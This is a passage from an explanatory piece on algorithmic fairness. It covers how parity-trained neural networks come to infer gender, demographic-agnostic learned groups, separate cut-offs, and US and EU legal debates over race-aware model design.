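The choice of proxy can also do lasting damage. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, point out that a model using an applicant's field as a proxy for gender rewards applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalizes those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This gives women who want to be admitted a reason to avoid fields with few women.

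### Networks that infer the group

A neural network trained for parity is harder to inspect than a hiring model with two inputs. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) looked inside such networks in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Each network predicted one trait, such as smiling, while a penalty during training pushed it to give the positive answer equally often to two groups, such as men and women. They tried 72 pairs of traits and 12 penalty strengths for each.

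They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict the protected trait from the network's last layer, the list of numbers the network uses to make its decision. In 71 of the 72 cases, enforcing parity more strongly made the trait easier to predict, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. For networks that judged whether a face was "attractive", the classifier's accuracy for gender rose by about 8 points, to 98%. These networks had not been trained to identify gender, but they learned to do so because that is the efficient way to treat men and women differently.

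To find out what the networks did with this information, Lohaus and colleagues built one that infers gender openly. It has two outputs, a score f(x) for the trait and an estimate g(x) that is near 0 for one gender and near 1 for the other, and it adds them together:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂

Suppose g is 1 for men, a₁ is −0.8 and a₂ is 0.4. Every woman's score rises by 0.4 and every man's falls by 0.4, which has the same effect as giving women and men separate cut-offs. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same last-layer numbers, so the researchers could merge them into one set of weights. The merged network looks like an ordinary network, with no visible component for gender.

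This network matched the decisions of a network trained for parity about as closely as a second parity network, trained from a different random start, would have. The researchers could therefore check what the network would have decided for each person if it had classified them as the other gender. For the label "attractive", up to 30% of decisions changed in the networks closest to parity, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. For smiling, where the gap between men and women was already small, few decisions changed and the researchers couldn't tell whether gender had played a part.

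Faces are an extreme case because they reveal gender almost perfectly. Loan records would give a network less information about group membership, so it would behave more like the hair-length rule and favor more of the wrong people. Lohaus and colleagues also don't expect their result to hold for methods that erase group information from the last layer, though they note that these methods usually reduce accuracy more.

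Explicitly inferring a person's group can itself be illegal. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as photographs of faces, to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inferring sex or labeling a lawfully acquired set of images. A developer in the EU could therefore label photographs by race to test a model, but deploying a version that inferred each customer's race from a photograph would be very risky.

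### Groups learned without demographic data

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, drop the protected attribute from training as well as prediction. Their method jointly trains a small neural network that sorts people into groups and a separate logistic regression for each group, aiming to come as close as possible to rationality and envy-freeness. A penalty keeps the network from putting nearly everyone in one group.

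They compared two learned groups with a single logistic regression and with separate models for two groups defined by a protected attribute. The shares of correct predictions on held-out records were:

| Prediction (attribute) | One model | Split by the attribute | Split by learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (race) | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Violent crime (race) | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
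| Credit risk (sex) | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Response to bank marketing (age) | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Splitting by race, sex or age did worse than a single model every time, and learned groups did better by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Part of that gain probably comes from flexibility, because a neural network that chooses between two logistic regressions is a more flexible blind model than one logistic regression. The table doesn't show how a single neural network would have done.

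The promise of "no harm" also applies to different groups here. Cai and colleagues found no violations of rationality or envy-freeness in three datasets, but they checked the groups that their network had created. A model can serve both of those groups well and still be worse for Black women, who may be spread across the two. To check this, the developer would need the demographic data that the method is meant to do without.

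The learned groups still reflect race and sex. In the arrest data, one group had a much higher share of nonwhite men under 45, and the other had a higher share of nonwhite women aged 25 to 45. When the researchers recreated this pattern by hand, using race, sex and age, they predicted arrests slightly better than by splitting on race alone (62.5% against 62.0%). A court that used a model with learned groups would therefore score many young nonwhite men with a separate formula, without anyone having decided to do so.

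### Whether such a model is blind

A model that doesn't use group membership gives the same answer to any two people with identical records. This guarantee is useful when the record is a short loan application, since a man and a woman may well submit the same one, but not when it is a photograph, because photographs of two different people won't be identical.

People who object to disparate treatment usually also want the decision-maker not to favor one sex or race. A blind model trained for parity doesn't meet this requirement, because the developer deliberately used the attribute to change who gets the job, and the model makes that change through proxies. The commentary on Regulation B treats a proxy used for that purpose as disparate treatment, and a parity penalty is close to written evidence of the purpose. The model that Cai and colleagues trained is easier to defend because its developers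 had no aim concerning race, even though its groups partly follow race.

Lohaus and colleagues cite *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), a dispute over whether North Carolina had drawn a voting district by race, to show that using proxies can count as disparate treatment. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the Supreme Court held only that the legislature's motive needed a trial, and in 2001 it sided with the state. The case does support the view that motive decides the matter, whether or not the rule explicitly mentions race.

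### A separate cut-off for each group

If a developer is going to favor a group, Lipton and colleagues prefer that the developer do so openly, with a separate cut-off for each group. Anyone can then see, for example, that women need 7 years of experience and men 13, and can argue about it. Separate cut-offs also avoid rejecting applicants for having short hair.

Separate cut-offs can also correct an error rather than equalize rates. The tool that federal probation officers use overestimates women's risk of arrest. Suppose that officers supervise people closely when their risk exceeds 40%, and that women have a true risk of 40% only when the tool's estimate is 55%. A cut-off of 55% for women would then apply the same standard to both sexes. But separate cut-offs don't change the ranking within each group, so they can't help if the model is bad at telling which women are at risk. Fixing that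 requires better inputs or a separate model.

Separate cut-offs for each group are the most transparent method, but unfortunately also the one that American statutes prohibit most clearly, in section 703(l) for employment tests and in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for loans. They remain possible for older borrowers and in much of medicine. In the EU, positive action gives employers somewhat more room to correct indirect discrimination.

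### The American dispute over race-aware design

American scholars disagree about whether using race only to design a model is discrimination. Joshua Kroll and colleagues advised in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that building fairness in at the start is legally safer than adjusting scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this advice relied on nobody knowing what happens inside the model. Once a developer can show that the model adjusts scores by inferred race, the distinction between the two approaches is hard to maintain.

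Jason Bent reached a similar view in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), where he imagines an employer who gives a promotion algorithm each applicant's race to offset the disparity it would otherwise produce. He argues that using racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the data appear only in training. He also proposes running the algorithm with and without the constraint, so that anyone whose result changes has evidence of different treatment. The 7% of decisions that change when a network is merely retrained are a problem for that test, because a single changed decision may be chance. A rejected applicant would have to show a systematic pattern. Bent nevertheless concluded that the law left room for such designs as a form of affirmative action.

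Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that preventing bias against Black people does not discriminate against white people. Scholars who appeal to affirmative action concede that it does and that it therefore needs a special justification. In Kim's view, every model depends on choices about data, inputs and the outcome to predict, so no single version is the correct one that white applicants are entitled to. An employer who corrects training data that misrepresent Black workers, she argues, improves the model without giving anyone a preference.

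Kim's argument is strongest where the correction makes predictions more accurate, and weakest where a developer knowingly gives up accuracy by adding a parity penalty. The developer may still be able to defend the penalty if the training labels are biased. If past managers underrated Black employees, a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same predicted rating are not really in the same situation. Lohaus and colleagues accept this as a possible, though narrow, defense.

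Deborah Hellman takes a third view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that because disparate treatment depends on intent, a model may sometimes use race even when making decisions. This applies to cases where race determines how other facts should be interpreted, such as when frequent changes of address predict crime in one group but not in another. Her argument supports split classifiers as much as training-only methods, but no court has adopted it for a prediction model.

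Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, were more pessimistic. They expected courts to treat most fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action" and strike them down, because the university cases demanded individual consideration and barred numerical weights for race. They found a better precedent in government contracting, where courts had accepted explicit racial preferences that made up for past discrimination. According to FinRegLab's *Affirmative Algorithms*, the adjustment must match the organization's own responsibility for past discrimination, so a bank could not correct for unfairness in society at large.

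Since 2023, their warning has looked right, but their remedy has looked less secure. *Students for Fair Admissions* did not rule out such remedies, but weeks later a federal court in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged when it awarded contracts. A developer who relies on the contracting cases now needs evidence about the particular organization, which few have an incentive to collect.

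Courts have not settled whether an organization may choose a race-neutral rule because of its racial effects. In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, Hellman observes that before 2023 the Supreme Court judged racial preferences partly by whether neutral means were available. It would be odd if the neutral means were now unlawful as well. In May 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia public high school's new admissions policy that reserved places for the best students from each middle school. The school board had wanted more diversity, and the share of places offered to Asian Americans had fallen. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. But the Justice Department's July 2025 guidance for organizations that receive federal money treats neutral criteria as unlawful if the organization chose them as substitutes for race.

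That uncertainty also affects the search for less discriminatory models. Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies covered by civil rights law should have a duty to carry out this search. Developers can usually build many models that are almost equally accurate but affect each group differently. Suppose a lender trains 50 blind models on different combinations of inputs, and 12 of them come within 0.2 points of the most accurate. If the approval rate for women is 78% of men's under one of these and 91% under another, the lender can choose the second with almost no loss of accuracy. The lender uses sex only to compare the models, not to train them or decide on applications. The smallest gap among 12 models is partly due to luck, so the lender should measure it again on records it hasn't used.

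A critic could object that the lender still picked a model for its effect on women, but it did so before anyone applied, when *Ricci* lets employers consider such effects. In January 2025 the CFPB was telling credit card lenders to look for less discriminatory alternatives, but its 2026 rule removed the federal reason to do so for most loans. There is still reason to look in mortgages, in employment and under state law. Even on the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII, a plaintiff can use such an alternative against an employer, so the employer is better off looking first.
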